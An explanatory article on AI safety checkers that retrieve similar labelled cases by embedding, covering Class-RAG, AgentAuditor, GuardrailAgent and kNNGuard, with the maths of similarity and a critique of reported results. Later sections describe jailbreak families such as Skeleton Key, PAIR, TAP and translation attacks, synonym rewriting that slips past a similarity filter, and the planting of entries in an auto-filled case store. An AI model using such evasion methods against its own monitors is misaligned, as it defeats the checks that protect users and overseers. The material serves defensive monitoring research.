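# Guiding safety judgements with the most similar stored cases, retrieved by embedding

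## What the method does and the terms it uses

Companies that offer AI systems to the public often run a safety checker alongside them. The checker looks at a user's prompt, the model's response, or the record of what an AI agent did, and returns a verdict, usually "safe" or "unsafe". An agent is a language model that can act, for instance by calling tools or running commands. Many checkers judge each input on its own, using a written policy or patterns learned in training. Retrieval-guided checkers first search a collection of past inputs that already have verdicts, then use the few most similar to the new input to reach a decision.

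A *reference case* is a stored input with its verdict and often an explanation. The *case store* is the whole collection of reference cases; papers also call it a library, memory, bank or knowledge base. The *analyser* is whatever gives the verdict on the new input, which in most systems is a language model.

### Why a checker would want past cases

Safe and unsafe inputs can lie very close together. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) give an example from the checker they built at Meta. The new prompt describes a surgeon's steady hand guiding a scalpel through delicate tissue. One stored case is nearly identical, "the surgeon's steady hand guides the scalpel, performing delicate surgery", and has the verdict unsafe, on the ground that a surgical scene might trigger self-harm. Another stored case, in which the surgeon has a "confident hand" and "maneuvers" the scalpel, has the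 verdict safe. The dataset gives unsafe as the correct answer for the new prompt. Nothing in the wording seems to justify the different verdicts, and many readers would call all three sentences harmless. The example shows how fine the distinctions can get, and how much a checker of this kind depends on the judgement of the people who assigned the verdicts.

A written policy does not remove the difficulty, because people who label content by the same guidelines often disagree, especially on borderline cases. Chen and colleagues also argue that no single list of harms fits every country, audience and product. Agents are even harder to judge, because the harm may lie in the circumstances and not show in the text. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a smart-home agent that turns off the air conditioning when the user asks. This is harmless on most days, but in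 freezing weather it can burst the pipes. In another example, a financial assistant makes a series of individually valid transfers that together lock money the user needs into risky investments. A policy writer can hardly list all such situations beforehand, but a past case with similar circumstances at least gives the analyser something concrete to compare.

Developers usually correct a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new labelled examples. They have to collect and label the examples, then run experiments before releasing the new version. Chen and colleagues, who developed the retrieval method, estimated in 2024 that this takes several days to weeks, while adding cases to a store takes minutes to hours, depending on how fast the search index updates. Adding cases is plausibly faster, since it changes no model weights. An operator can also keep a separate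 store for each product or policy, which costs less than maintaining a separate model for each.

### One input, step by step

Take the surgeon prompt again and follow it through.

1. An embedding model converts the prompt into an *embedding*: a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, which the model computes so that texts it treats as alike get nearby lists. The operator has already run the same model over every reference case and kept the results, so only the new prompt needs processing.
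2. A search program compares the new embedding with the stored ones and returns the cases whose embeddings are closest. These are the *nearest neighbours*.
3. The system inserts a fixed number of them, *k*, into the analyser's prompt, with their verdicts and any explanations, next to the new input.
4. The analyser processes all of this together and returns a verdict.

Some systems skip the last two steps and use a *neighbour vote*, which takes the verdict directly from the neighbours' labels without a language model. If two of the three nearest cases are labelled unsafe, the new input counts as unsafe. Other systems add a *reranking* stage between the search and the analyser. The search returns a longer list of candidates, then a second, finer comparison reorders them and keeps only the best.

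General-purpose embeddings capture what a text is about far more than whether it breaks a rule, so the surgeon sentences are close together regardless of their verdicts. The search can therefore find cases on the right topic without settling whether the text breaks a rule, which is the main reason for having an analyser.

### What "near" means

The commonest measure of nearness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings a and b it is

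cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real embeddings are long, but three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Let a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (2, 1, 2). The products are 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8. Each vector has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. A cosine of 0 means that they stand at right angles, as (1, 2, 2) and (2, −2, 1) do.

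The other common measure is straight-line distance, also called Euclidean or L2 distance, which can rank neighbours differently from cosine. For example, c = (2, 4, 4) points in the same direction as a = (1, 2, 2) but is twice as long, so their cosine is 1 and the distance between them is 3. The distance from a to b is only about 1.41, so b is the nearer neighbour of a by distance, even though c is nearer by cosine.

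The disagreement disappears once every vector has length 1, and many systems rescale their embeddings to make this so. Expanding the squared distance gives

|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

because both squared lengths are then 1 and the dot product equals the cosine. A higher cosine always means a smaller distance, so the two measures put the cases in the same order. The example confirms it: rescaled, a and b become (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), their squared distance is 2/9, and 2 − 2 × 8/9 is also 2/9. With length-1 embeddings, then, the choice between the two has no effect on which cases come back. The choice of embedding model can matter a good deal more.

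### How researchers score a checker

A checker can err by flagging safe inputs or missing unsafe ones. *Precision* is the share of flagged inputs that are unsafe, and *recall* is the share of unsafe inputs that the checker flags. Suppose 10 out of 100 prompts are unsafe, and a checker flags 12 prompts, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 8/12, or 0.67, and its recall is 8/10, or 0.80.

*F1* combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

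F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73 in this example. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a checker that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of only 0.18, with a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.10. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be high even when a checker misses every unsafe prompt. The checker in the example has an accuracy of 94%, but one that called every prompt safe would still reach 90%.

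All of these figures depend on a cut-off. Many analysers output a probability that the input is unsafe, and someone has to choose how high that probability must be for the system to block the input. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision. The *AUPRC* is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall for every possible cut-off. It runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 1 means that every unsafe input ranked above every safe one. An analyser that ranked inputs at random would score roughly the share of unsafe inputs in the test set, about 0.10 in the example, so the same AUPRC can be good on one test set and poor on another.

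Chen and colleagues chose AUPRC because it focuses on the unsafe class, which suits test sets where unsafe inputs are rare. Luo and colleagues report F1 and accuracy, multiplied by 100. AUPRC and F1 measure different things, so an AUPRC of 0.90 and an F1 of 90 can't be used to compare the two systems.

### Where the idea comes from

The neighbour vote is much older than language models. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, studied its simplest form, in which a new item takes the label of the closest labelled item. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, reported their main result, that the rule's probability of error is at most twice the Bayes minimum, the lowest error any rule could achieve. If the best possible classifier errs on 5% of inputs, the nearest-neighbour rule errs on at most 10%. This bound assumes an unlimited supply of labelled items,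 but a safety checker has a finite store and users who may be trying to get around it.

Case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that developed in the 1980s, studied how to use a similar case beyond copying its label. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) describe a physician who is reminded of a patient he treated two weeks earlier and reuses that diagnosis and treatment. They add that the patients should resemble each other in their symptoms, not their hair colour. Matching on irrelevant features is still the central worry about embeddings. Their cycle has four steps: retrieve the most similar cases, reuse what they contain, revise the proposed solution, and retain whatever is useful for future cases. They also split retrieval into a rough first match and a more careful selection, much as systems with reranking do now. They survey work by Edwina Rissland's group in Massachusetts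 that used legal precedents to build arguments for both parties to a dispute. A checker that retrieves safe and unsafe cases together does something similar.

The last development the method needed was large language models, which can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Earlier prompts used the same examples for every question, but from about 2021 researchers began choosing examples similar to the new question. By then developers were also using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), mostly for factual questions. In RAG, a program fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. A retrieval-guided safety checker uses the same techniques for classification.

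### Class-RAG and AgentAuditor

Class-RAG, which Chen and colleagues at Meta described in December 2024, classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. Its store has a safe half and an unsafe half, and each entry holds a prompt, its verdict, its embedding and a short explanation. When a new prompt arrives, an embedding model called DRAGON RoBERTa converts it into a vector, and Faiss, a software library for fast similarity search, finds the two nearest entries in each half by L2 distance. The standard setting therefore has k = 4, and a vote among the neighbours would always tie, two against two. The decision is instead made by the analyser, a version of Llama-3-8B (a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters) that the team fine-tuned for the job. Its prompt contains the four cases with their verdicts and explanations, followed by the new text. They trained it to give the verdict first, then the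 cases behind it and a brief reason. In use it stops after the verdict, and the system takes the probability of the word "unsafe" as its score. This keeps the delay short, but an operator who wants to know why a prompt failed has only the four retrieved cases to go on.

AgentAuditor (Luo and colleagues, June 2025) judges whole records of agent behaviour without any fine-tuning. A general-purpose language model first writes three short phrases describing the record's scenario (such as code generation), the type of risk, and the agent's behaviour (such as misusing a tool, or refusing). An embedding model, Nomic-Embed-Text-v1.5, then produces four embeddings, one for the full record and one for each phrase. The system compares full-record embeddings to shortlist the 8 stored cases with the highest cosine similarity. It then reranks those 8 by a weighted sum of the cosines for scenario, risk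 type and behaviour, using weights set by experiment, and keeps the best 3. For the air-conditioning record, the first pass might retrieve smart-home cases of every sort, and the second would rank higher those in which an agent obeyed a routine request and damaged the house. Each stored case includes step-by-step reasoning that leads to its verdict. The system presents the 3 cases with their reasoning as worked examples, followed by the new record, and the same language model reasons its way to a verdict in the same manner. Writing out the reasoning takes more time and computing power than Class-RAG's one-word answer, which is less of a problem when auditing finished records than when a user is waiting for a reply.

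## Building the store of reference cases

Class-RAG and AgentAuditor return the nearest stored cases even when none of them resembles the new input. The people who build the store therefore have to decide which past inputs to include and what to record about each one.

### What an entry holds

Besides the text, verdict and embeddings, each entry has an explanation written by a language model. Chen and colleagues gave Llama-3-70b, a larger relative of their analyser, each prompt with its harm category and verdict, and asked for a reason of at most 50 words. Luo and colleagues asked their model for a much more detailed explanation, which assessed the user's request, the agent's thinking, any outside resources and the agent's response in turn, then finished with an overall analysis leading to the verdict.

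In both systems the model is given the verdict before it writes the explanation, and AgentAuditor's instructions tell it not to question or contradict the label. This is sensible, because worked examples that reason to the wrong answer would do more harm than good. But the explanation is therefore no evidence for the verdict, and the model will fluently defend a wrong label. The sample reasoning in AgentAuditor's instructions contains the line "Thinking process is incomplete regarding safety concerns, so it is safe", which reads as if it were worked out backwards from the answer.

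An entry can also lack a usable explanation. Chen and colleagues print a Class-RAG entry that labels a sentence about a greybeard telling tales of his youth as unsafe. Its explanation reads "fail to query metagen", which looks like an error message from the program that should have produced the explanation. A simple check before indexing would catch such entries.

### Choosing cases by clustering

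Both teams divided their data into clusters of similar items and kept one item from each. An operator could store every labelled input, since similarity search works on very large collections, but each entry needs a verdict and an explanation, and a dozen near-copies of one input could take up all the places in the analyser's prompt.

Class-RAG chooses its reference cases with k-means clustering. The user picks a number of clusters, and the program places that many centres among the embeddings. It assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Chen and colleagues started from the 61,128 training prompts of CoPro, a dataset that labels each prompt with a concept. For each concept, they grouped the safe and unsafe prompts separately into 7 clusters each and kept the central example of every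 cluster. This gave 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe cases, about 12% of the original prompts. Working concept by concept keeps common topics from crowding out rare ones, and clustering safe and unsafe prompts separately keeps their numbers about equal.

To cluster whole records, AgentAuditor rescales each record's four embeddings to length 1, weights them and joins them end to end. It compresses the result with principal component analysis, a standard way of describing data with fewer numbers, then groups the shorter vectors with FINCH, a clustering method that needs no preset number of clusters. FINCH links each record to its nearest neighbour, and records connected by a chain of links form a cluster. Suppose A and B are each other's nearest neighbours, C's nearest neighbour is B, and D and E are nearest to each other. The first pass gives two clusters, {A, B, C} and {D, E}. FINCH then replaces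 each cluster with its average and repeats the linking, producing fewer, larger clusters each time.

AgentAuditor picks whichever of these levels has a number of clusters closest to 10% of the number of records in the dataset, then keeps the record nearest the centre of each cluster. The number of clusters can differ widely between levels. R-Judge, a benchmark of agent records labelled safe or unsafe, has 564 records, so 10% would be 56, but the closest level had 24 clusters.

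FINCH doesn't use the verdicts, so people need to label only the records it selects. Luo and colleagues consider this a large reduction in labelling, since R-Judge needed 24 labelled records, while fine-tuning ShieldAgent, a rival checker, took 4,000. However, FINCH doesn't guarantee a balance of safe and unsafe cases, which Class-RAG ensures by clustering the two separately.

Both procedures also tend to lose unusual cases. FINCH always links a record to at least one other, so an isolated record can't form its own cluster and is unlikely to be the one nearest a centre. Luo and colleagues accept this because they consider the lessons from outliers less general. Chen and colleagues later built a second store from other datasets and also discarded every cluster with fewer than two examples. This is reasonable for a typical stream of inputs, but a rare and serious harm may have only one known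 example, which an operator would probably want to add by hand.

### How much the choice of cases matters

Luo and colleagues used R-Judge to compare several ways of filling the store. The analyser was Gemini-2.0-Flash-thinking, a Google model since superseded. They set k-means and k-medoids to produce 24 clusters, the same number as FINCH. K-medoids resembles k-means but requires each cluster centre to be an actual item. DBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and sets aside isolated ones, produced only 14 cases.

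| How the store was filled | Accuracy (%) | F1 (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| FINCH | 96.10 | 96.31 |
| K-means | 86.96 | 88.11 |
| K-medoids | 86.79 | 89.66 |
| DBSCAN | 84.12 | 85.94 |
| No clustering | 73.58 | 78.68 |
| No stored cases | 81.21 | 82.27 |

The run without clustering did worse than the model with no stored cases at all. The published scores imply that it wrongly flagged 126 of the 266 safe records and missed 23 of the 298 unsafe ones. Without any cases, the same model wrongly flagged 54 and missed 52. So a poorly chosen store seems to have made the analyser flag far too many safe records, even though it caught more of the unsafe ones.

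The nine-point lead of FINCH over k-means is harder to interpret because chance affects both which records are tested and which cases are stored. Nine points is about 49 of the roughly 540 test records left after the 24 stored records are set aside. The choice of test records alone makes each accuracy uncertain by two or three points either way, so a nine-point gap would be convincing if that were the only source of chance. But all the verdicts in a run draw on the same 24 cases, so exchanging a few of them could change many verdicts at once. K-means starts from randomly placed centres and can choose a different 24 each time. The comparison gives one figure per method and no spread across repeated runs, so it doesn't show whether the lead comes from a better method or a lucky selection.

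Luo and colleagues' explanation doesn't settle the matter either. They credit FINCH with finding the right number of clusters by itself, but k-means and k-medoids were using FINCH's number. They also set several of AgentAuditor's weights by trial and error and acknowledge that these need further verification. If they tuned the weights with FINCH in place, the other methods ran with weights chosen for FINCH.

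Luo and colleagues state that they left the 24 stored records out of every test, which would leave 540 of the benchmark's 564 records. But AgentAuditor's 96.10% matches 542 correct verdicts out of 564, and no whole number out of 540 gives it. The k-means and k-medoids figures match neither total, which leaves some doubt about whether all the methods were tested on the same records. Counting the stored records couldn't explain AgentAuditor's lead, since even if it got all 24 right, it would still have 518 of the other 540 right, or 95.9%.

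It seems safe to conclude that the choice of cases matters a lot and that careless selection can do harm. Establishing whether FINCH is really nine points better than k-means would require a replication with repeated runs, other benchmarks and a random choice of 24 cases for comparison.

### Coverage and size

Even a well-chosen sample of one dataset may contain few cases similar to the inputs in another. Chen and colleagues tested this by running Class-RAG on two outside datasets. I2P++ combines unsafe prompts for image generators with captions of ordinary photographs, which they assumed were all safe. Unsafe Diffusion (UD) is smaller and more like the CoPro data.

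Reference cases that don't fit can be worse than none. With its original store of 7,050 cases, Class-RAG had an AUPRC of 0.229 on I2P++. The same analyser scored 0.377 without any reference cases, although its training had always included them. On UD, the original store also did slightly worse than no cases, at 0.917 against 0.959.

One printed example suggests why. The input is a photo caption about a clock tower behind a building, with stray spaces inserted into the words. The four nearest stored cases were the greybeard, an old man with a cane, a dancer at a festival and a giggling child. None of them involves a clock tower, and the first two were marked unsafe. Because Class-RAG always takes two cases from each half of its store, the analyser received two irrelevant cases marked unsafe along with a harmless caption.

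Chen and colleagues then added 1,691 cases from the validation portions of I2P++ and UD, which they had not used for testing. The score rose to 0.791 on I2P++ and to 0.985 on UD. They also tried smaller additions, made by clustering the 1,691 cases again into fewer groups. The averages below cover the original text and eight versions altered with changes such as typing errors, split words and look-alike characters.

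| Cases added | I2P++, original text | I2P++, average | UD, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.229 | 0.235 | 0.914 |
| 212 | 0.548 | 0.501 | 0.959 |
| 425 | 0.634 | 0.554 | 0.963 |
| 850 | 0.685 | 0.577 | 0.964 |
| 1,691 | 0.791 | 0.677 | 0.974 |

(One table in the paper prints 0.912 for the last I2P++ average. Its own rows average 0.676, and the text gives 0.677.)

The results support the claim that performance improves when the added cases give better coverage of the test's datasets, which is narrower than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that performance grows with the size of the store. The first 212 added cases made the store only 3% larger but more than doubled the average score on I2P++, so size alone can't explain the gain. All the added cases came from the same datasets as the test, and the experiment includes no run with 1,691 irrelevant cases to isolate the effect of size. The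 gains were also uneven. With split words, the score on I2P++ fell from 0.525 to 0.486 when the addition grew from 425 to 850 cases, before rising to 0.613.

The result is most relevant to an operator who has already collected and labelled some of the new traffic. It is weaker evidence about harms nobody has seen yet. It may also slightly overstate the method's performance, because photo captions have a recognisable style, and the analyser could have learned from the added cases that anything in that style is safe. Coverage may matter less when the entries contain full reasoning, since AgentAuditor still improved on the model alone when it used a store taken from another dataset.

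### Storing attacks or describing them

Each entry described so far is a particular prompt or record with its verdict. An operator can also store descriptions of how a kind of attack works. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that stores both kinds of entry to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its own safety training.

The system checks new prompts against two stores. The Prompt Knowledge Base holds about 2,400 jailbreak prompts from public datasets, and the Material Knowledge Base holds summaries of 30 research papers, each describing an attack strategy. A similarity search first compares a new prompt with the stored prompts and computes a score from the three closest matches. If the score is high enough, the system refuses the request. Otherwise, an agent running on a language model (GPT-4.1-mini in the main tests) assesses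 whether the prompt fits any of the described strategies. A third store, with about 900 responses from successful jailbreaks, helps the system check the protected model's responses.

A concrete entry matches prompts that resemble it in wording or content. This works very well for attacks that reuse a template, such as a fixed instruction to play a character with no rules, because only the harmful request changes between uses. A description of an attack strategy can match prompts that share no wording with any known attack, if the strategy is visible in their text.

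Chang and colleagues tested each store separately on nine families of attack against ChatGLM3-6B, an older model that they chose for its weak protection. For most families the 30 descriptions were enough by themselves. The concrete prompts were more useful against two of the more inventive methods, PAIR and TAP, in which an attacking language model keeps rewriting a prompt according to how the target responds. The Material Knowledge Base included summaries of the papers that introduced both methods, so missing descriptions don't explain the result. A likelier reason is that PAIR and TAP are procedures for arriving at a prompt, and the finished prompt may show little sign of the procedure. Even with the whole system running, these two were among the hardest families to catch, with detection rates between 70% and 91% depending on the model under attack.

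Each store catches some attacks that the other misses. In another test, Chang and colleagues had a language model replace words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until a prompt no longer resembled the stored ones. This got 232 prompts past the similarity search, but the comparison with described strategies caught 184 of them. Only 20 of the 1,440 prompts produced a successful jailbreak, compared with about 70 (4.9%) before the rewriting, so replacing words probably damaged many of the attacks as well.

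The concrete store may contain harmless prompts because a program filled it without manual review. The program searched for datasets with jailbreak-related titles, ranked them by likes and downloads, and extracted their prompts. One entry asks for a travel itinerary with a budget and safety advice, and the published excerpt contains nothing harmful. This entry caused a false alarm when a test prompt asked for a one-day tour of Rome. Only 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts caused false alarms, but unlike Class-RAG's store, this one has no safe examples to weigh against a bad entry.

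### Updating without retraining

Adding a reference case changes the analyser's prompt but not its weights. If a harmful kind of prompt starts to get through, a moderator can label a few examples and add them to the store, and the system will retrieve them for the next prompt of that kind. The I2P++ experiment shows this on a larger scale, with the score rising from 0.229 to 0.791 while the weights stayed the same.

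Other changes take more work. If a company decides that surgical scenes are acceptable, someone has to find and correct every stored case that reflects the old rule, or the search will keep returning them. Replacing the embedding model means re-embedding every stored case, because embeddings from two different models can't be compared. A new case can also affect inputs that nobody had in mind, since any prompt close to it may retrieve it.

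GuardrailAgent partly automates the collection of cases. When the input check misses a jailbreak and the response check catches it, the system saves the missed prompt as a candidate for the Prompt Knowledge Base. Chang and colleagues tested this without outside material, so the checker could learn only from its own mistakes. Its detection rate on a mix of attacks rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 jailbreak prompts. Much of the gain came from template attacks, where detection of some families approached 100% after a few examples. Detection of PAIR and TAP attacks improved much less. The system can't add descriptions to the Material Knowledge Base this way, because new entries there come only from published work.

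Automatic collection may let an attacker plant entries, and it can only collect failures that are detected. In a test limited to jailbreaks that had drawn unsafe responses from ChatGLM3-6B, the input check missed 13.7% even with a fully stocked store. The response check caught 15.9% of those, so about five in six of the missed attacks would never have become candidates for the store.

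## How the embedding decides which cases count as near

An embedding search can compare texts only on the features that the embedding model encodes. A stored case helps a safety checker most when it is harmful, or harmless, for the same reason as the new input. But developers train most embedding models for other purposes, and the resulting embeddings mainly reflect subject and wording.

### Topic and harm

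Embedding models are often trained on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training moves the embeddings of each pair closer together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. Subject matter is usually the best guide to which passage answers which question, so the embeddings come to represent it in detail. Whether a text breaks a safety policy rarely affects the training, so the embeddings may represent it only weakly.

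A search on such embeddings can return cases that share a subject but differ in harm. For example, a question about keeping a dog away from chocolate is close to one about poisoning a neighbour's dog with it. The search can also miss cases with the same fault in a different setting. The smart-home agent that burst the pipes and the financial assistant that locked up its user's money both did harm through routine actions in the wrong circumstances, but their records share little vocabulary.

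*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how well embeddings separate safe from unsafe text on the same topic. The main test used two human-labelled datasets of model responses, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and kept only prompts or pairs with both a safe and an unsafe response. Kadadekar averaged the embeddings of known safe responses to make a "safe prototype", then scored new responses by their cosine similarity to it. AUROC here is the probability that a random safe response scores higher than a random unsafe one. Across four embedding models, the prototype's AUROC was between 0.457 and 0.545, where guessing gives 0.5.

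The geometry explains why. Let s be the average embedding of the safe responses and u the average of the unsafe ones. On similarity to s, safe responses beat unsafe ones by an average of

(s · s − u · s) / |s|

This is negative whenever u extends further in the direction of s than s itself does. For example, if s = (0.6, 0.1) and u = (0.7, −0.1), then s · s is 0.37 and u · s is 0.41, so unsafe responses score, on average, as more similar to the safe prototype than safe ones do. The cosine between these two averages is about 0.95. In the two datasets it was between 0.947 and 0.999.

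Scoring along the difference s − u works better, because the average gap between safe and unsafe scores is then |s − u|², which can't be negative and is 0.05 in the example. This score reached an AUROC of 0.588 to 0.738 on the same embeddings. So the embeddings contain some information about harm, but it is slight compared with what the safe and unsafe responses have in common. Finding it requires comparing the safe responses with a second group that includes enough unsafe ones. Kadadekar also tried replacing u with the average of an unlabelled mix of responses. On BeaverTails, where 57% of the mix was unsafe, the AUROC was 0.581 to 0.609, nearly as good as the 0.588 to 0.622 with both safe and unsafe labels. When only 5% of the mix was unsafe, the AUROC fell to between 0.481 and 0.530, close to guessing.

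Topic can also make an embedding seem better at detecting harm than it is. Kadadekar embedded the prompts without the responses that the labels describe, and could still predict the labels with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.83 on the full datasets. With matched responses, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.55. Topic matching will raise scores in the same way on any benchmark whose harmful and harmless items cover different subjects.

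Kadadekar's study tested averages, so its figures don't directly measure retrieval-guided checkers, whose nearest-neighbour searches can pick up local patterns that an average loses. The figures do support storing both safe and unsafe cases, as Class-RAG does. *Trust the Typical* (2026) reports state-of-the-art results on 18 benchmarks for a detector that learns only from safe prompts and flags whatever deviates from them. This seems to conflict with Kadadekar's result, but the detector models the whole distribution of safe prompts, an approach that result doesn't rule out. It also judges prompts, and harmful prompts often differ from harmless ones in subject.

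### Embedding the text as it stands

Matching on wording helps when harmful inputs share wording, as jailbreaks built from a template do. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how well a search identifies the type of attack. Their system, Safety Context Retrieval, stores harmful prompts with suitable refusals. It adds the 4 nearest examples to the prompt of the model it protects, so that the model itself refuses similar requests.

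The test used a store of 500 to 50,000 harmful prompts, plus a few examples of one new attack, and checked whether the 4 cases nearest to a test prompt used the same attack as the prompt. Two of the attacks wrap the harmful request in distinctive text. Skeleton Key is meant to persuade a model to answer anything as long as it adds a warning, and ReNeLLM hides a rewritten request inside a task such as completing code. For both, nearly all the retrieved cases used the same attack as the test prompt once the store held 8 to 16 examples of it.

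The search was less accurate for the third attack, which translates the request into Marathi. Chen, Wei and colleagues point out that the store already contained some multilingual prompts, which may have been suitable matches. The embedding model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, may also place a translation close to its original, which would make the search favour English prompts on the same topic.

Better retrieval didn't always mean a better defence. In later tests, the translation attack never succeeded against the protected models, while Skeleton Key still succeeded in 20.4% of attempts. Skeleton Key was also the stronger attack against undefended models, succeeding 53.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% for translation. The retrieval test used only harmful cases, so it doesn't show whether the search can distinguish an attack from a harmless prompt in the same style. The large embedding model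 also took 29.0 GB of graphics memory, almost as much as the 30.3 GB used by the model it helped to protect.

Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, used a neighbour vote on a collection of 17,085 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks. They report that L2 distance gave "very poor" results compared with cosine similarity, but they give no figures and don't say whether they rescaled the embeddings to length 1. Both measures return the same neighbours when all embeddings have length 1, so either the lengths varied or the difference arose when they turned the neighbours into a score. To get that score, they averaged a value for each retrieved case, positive for jailbreaks and negative for other prompts. If that value was the distance itself, more distant neighbours would have counted for more, which would hurt any detector.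 An operator whose embeddings have length 1 can ignore this finding.

Their comparison between the neighbour vote and a trained classifier is more informative. Both used embeddings from NV-Embed, a large model that represents each text as 4,096 numbers. Over five rounds of training and testing on different parts of the data, copying the single nearest neighbour's label gave an average F1 of 0.79, and a small neural network averaged 0.82. A trained network can rely on the numbers that distinguish jailbreaks, whereas cosine similarity weights all 4,096 equally.

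Training has its own risks, though. Galinkin and Sablotny's best detector on the main test set was a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) trained on embeddings from a model called Snowflake. It had an F1 of 0.83 there, but missed 81% of the labelled jailbreaks in another dataset, ToxicChat. They didn't try the neighbour vote on ToxicChat, so it's unclear whether it would have done better.

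### Embedding features written by a model

AgentAuditor also compares short descriptions of the scenario, risk and behaviour. For the air-conditioning record, these might be "smart home", "property damage" and "followed an instruction without checking the conditions". The last could match a record about money or medicine that otherwise shares no words with this one. But a model writes these descriptions, and if it overlooks the risk of frozen pipes, the search will tend to return cases where nothing went wrong.

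The method uses the descriptions only after a first search on the full text has picked 8 candidates. On R-Judge, the store held only 24 cases, so a case with the right fault in a different setting had a fair chance of being among the 8. In a store of thousands, such a case might never reach the second stage.

Luo and colleagues ran AgentAuditor with and without the descriptions. Removing them lowered accuracy on R-Judge from 96.10% to 94.13% and the share of unsafe records caught from 96.31% to 92.91%. Gemini-2.0-Flash-thinking alone had an accuracy of 81.21%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the descriptions. The two points of accuracy they added may not come from better matching, because the descriptions also help decide which records the clustering step puts in the store.

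They also compared embedding models and dimensions, meaning how many numbers each embedding contains. The last column converts the accuracies into correct verdicts out of R-Judge's 564 records. All seven accuracies are consistent with that total.

| Embedding | Accuracy (%) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 88.12 | 497 |
| Nomic, 384 dimensions | 91.67 | 517 |
| Nomic, 512 dimensions | 96.10 | 542 |
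| Nomic, 768 dimensions | 93.62 | 528 |
| Stella, 512 dimensions | 96.28 | 543 |
| Stella, 4,096 dimensions | 91.13 | 514 |
| NV-Embed | 90.96 | 513 |

NV-Embed is the largest of the four models, but only MiniLM's run did worse, so size doesn't guarantee better retrieval here. The order of the runs supports few other conclusions. Stella led Nomic at 512 dimensions by one record, and Nomic did better at 512 dimensions than at 768 by 14 records, which is close to what the choice of test records could produce by chance.

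The larger gaps are harder to dismiss, but as in the clustering comparison, every verdict in a run depends on the same small store. AgentAuditor uses the embeddings both to choose which cases to store and to search them, so changing the embedding model can change which cases are stored and which are retrieved. Nomic's shorter embeddings are the first part of its longer ones, so its 768-number embedding contains everything in its 512-number one. A gain of 25 records followed by a loss of 14 therefore looks more like the effect of swapping a few stored cases than a real optimum at 512.

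The weights that Luo and colleagues set by trial and error may also favour AgentAuditor's standard embedding, Nomic at 512 dimensions. The table gives only one figure per setting on one benchmark, so it is a good reason to try several embedding models but a poor guide to choosing one. An operator would do better to compare the models on local data, testing each with several case stores.

### Using a model's hidden activations

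When a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called hidden activations, for every *token* (a word or piece of a word). The last token's activations draw on the whole prompt and can serve as its embedding. If an operator puts an instruction before the prompt, such as "Decide whether this request is allowed", the activations will partly reflect that instruction, whereas an ordinary sentence embedding of the prompt would be the same whatever the operator wanted to check.

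*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) presents a checker built on this idea. It uses a language model without fine-tuning it, along with a store of 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts.

1. It records the last-token activations of all 100 stored prompts at 9 layers spread through the model.
2. For a new prompt, it finds the 13 nearest cases at each layer. Distance here is 1 minus the cosine similarity.
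3. The neighbours vote, and each vote has a weight of 1 divided by the distance.
4. It combines the layers' scores, giving more weight to layers where the stored safe and unsafe cases are further apart relative to the spread within each group.

With distance d and a label y of 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, the score at one layer is

score = Σ(y / d) / Σ(1 / d)

Suppose the score used only three neighbours: an unsafe case at distance 0.2, a safe one at 0.4 and an unsafe one at 0.5. Their weights would be 5, 2.5 and 2, and the score would be 7/9.5, or 0.74. kNNGuard computes a similar score from ordinary sentence embeddings. If one of the two scores is clearly further from 0.5, the system uses that one. Otherwise, it blends them.

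Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026), an article by the security company that developed the system with Lancaster University, gives an average F1 of 87.4% across six kinds of prompt. F1 was 99.1% for code instructions, 99.3% for code outputs and 95.3% for medical prompts, where the checker mostly has to recognise whether a text is on topic. If 87.4% is a simple average, the average for general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) was about 77%. Topic detection, which is easier, therefore raises the overall average considerably.

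*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026), an independent retest of the method, shows more clearly when activations help. It used two small language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, and scored the activations and sentence embeddings separately. It tested them on two datasets. Aegis 2.0 labels prompts for harmful content, while HaluBench contains passages with questions and answers, and the checker has to decide whether the passage supports the answer. The table gives average AUROC for the two models, and "long" means over 1,000 tokens.

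| Task | Reference cases | Activations | Sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers, short inputs | Short | 0.994 | 0.52 |
| Unsupported answers, long inputs | Long | 0.607 | 0.489 |
| Harmful content, long inputs | Short | 0.554 | 0.785 |
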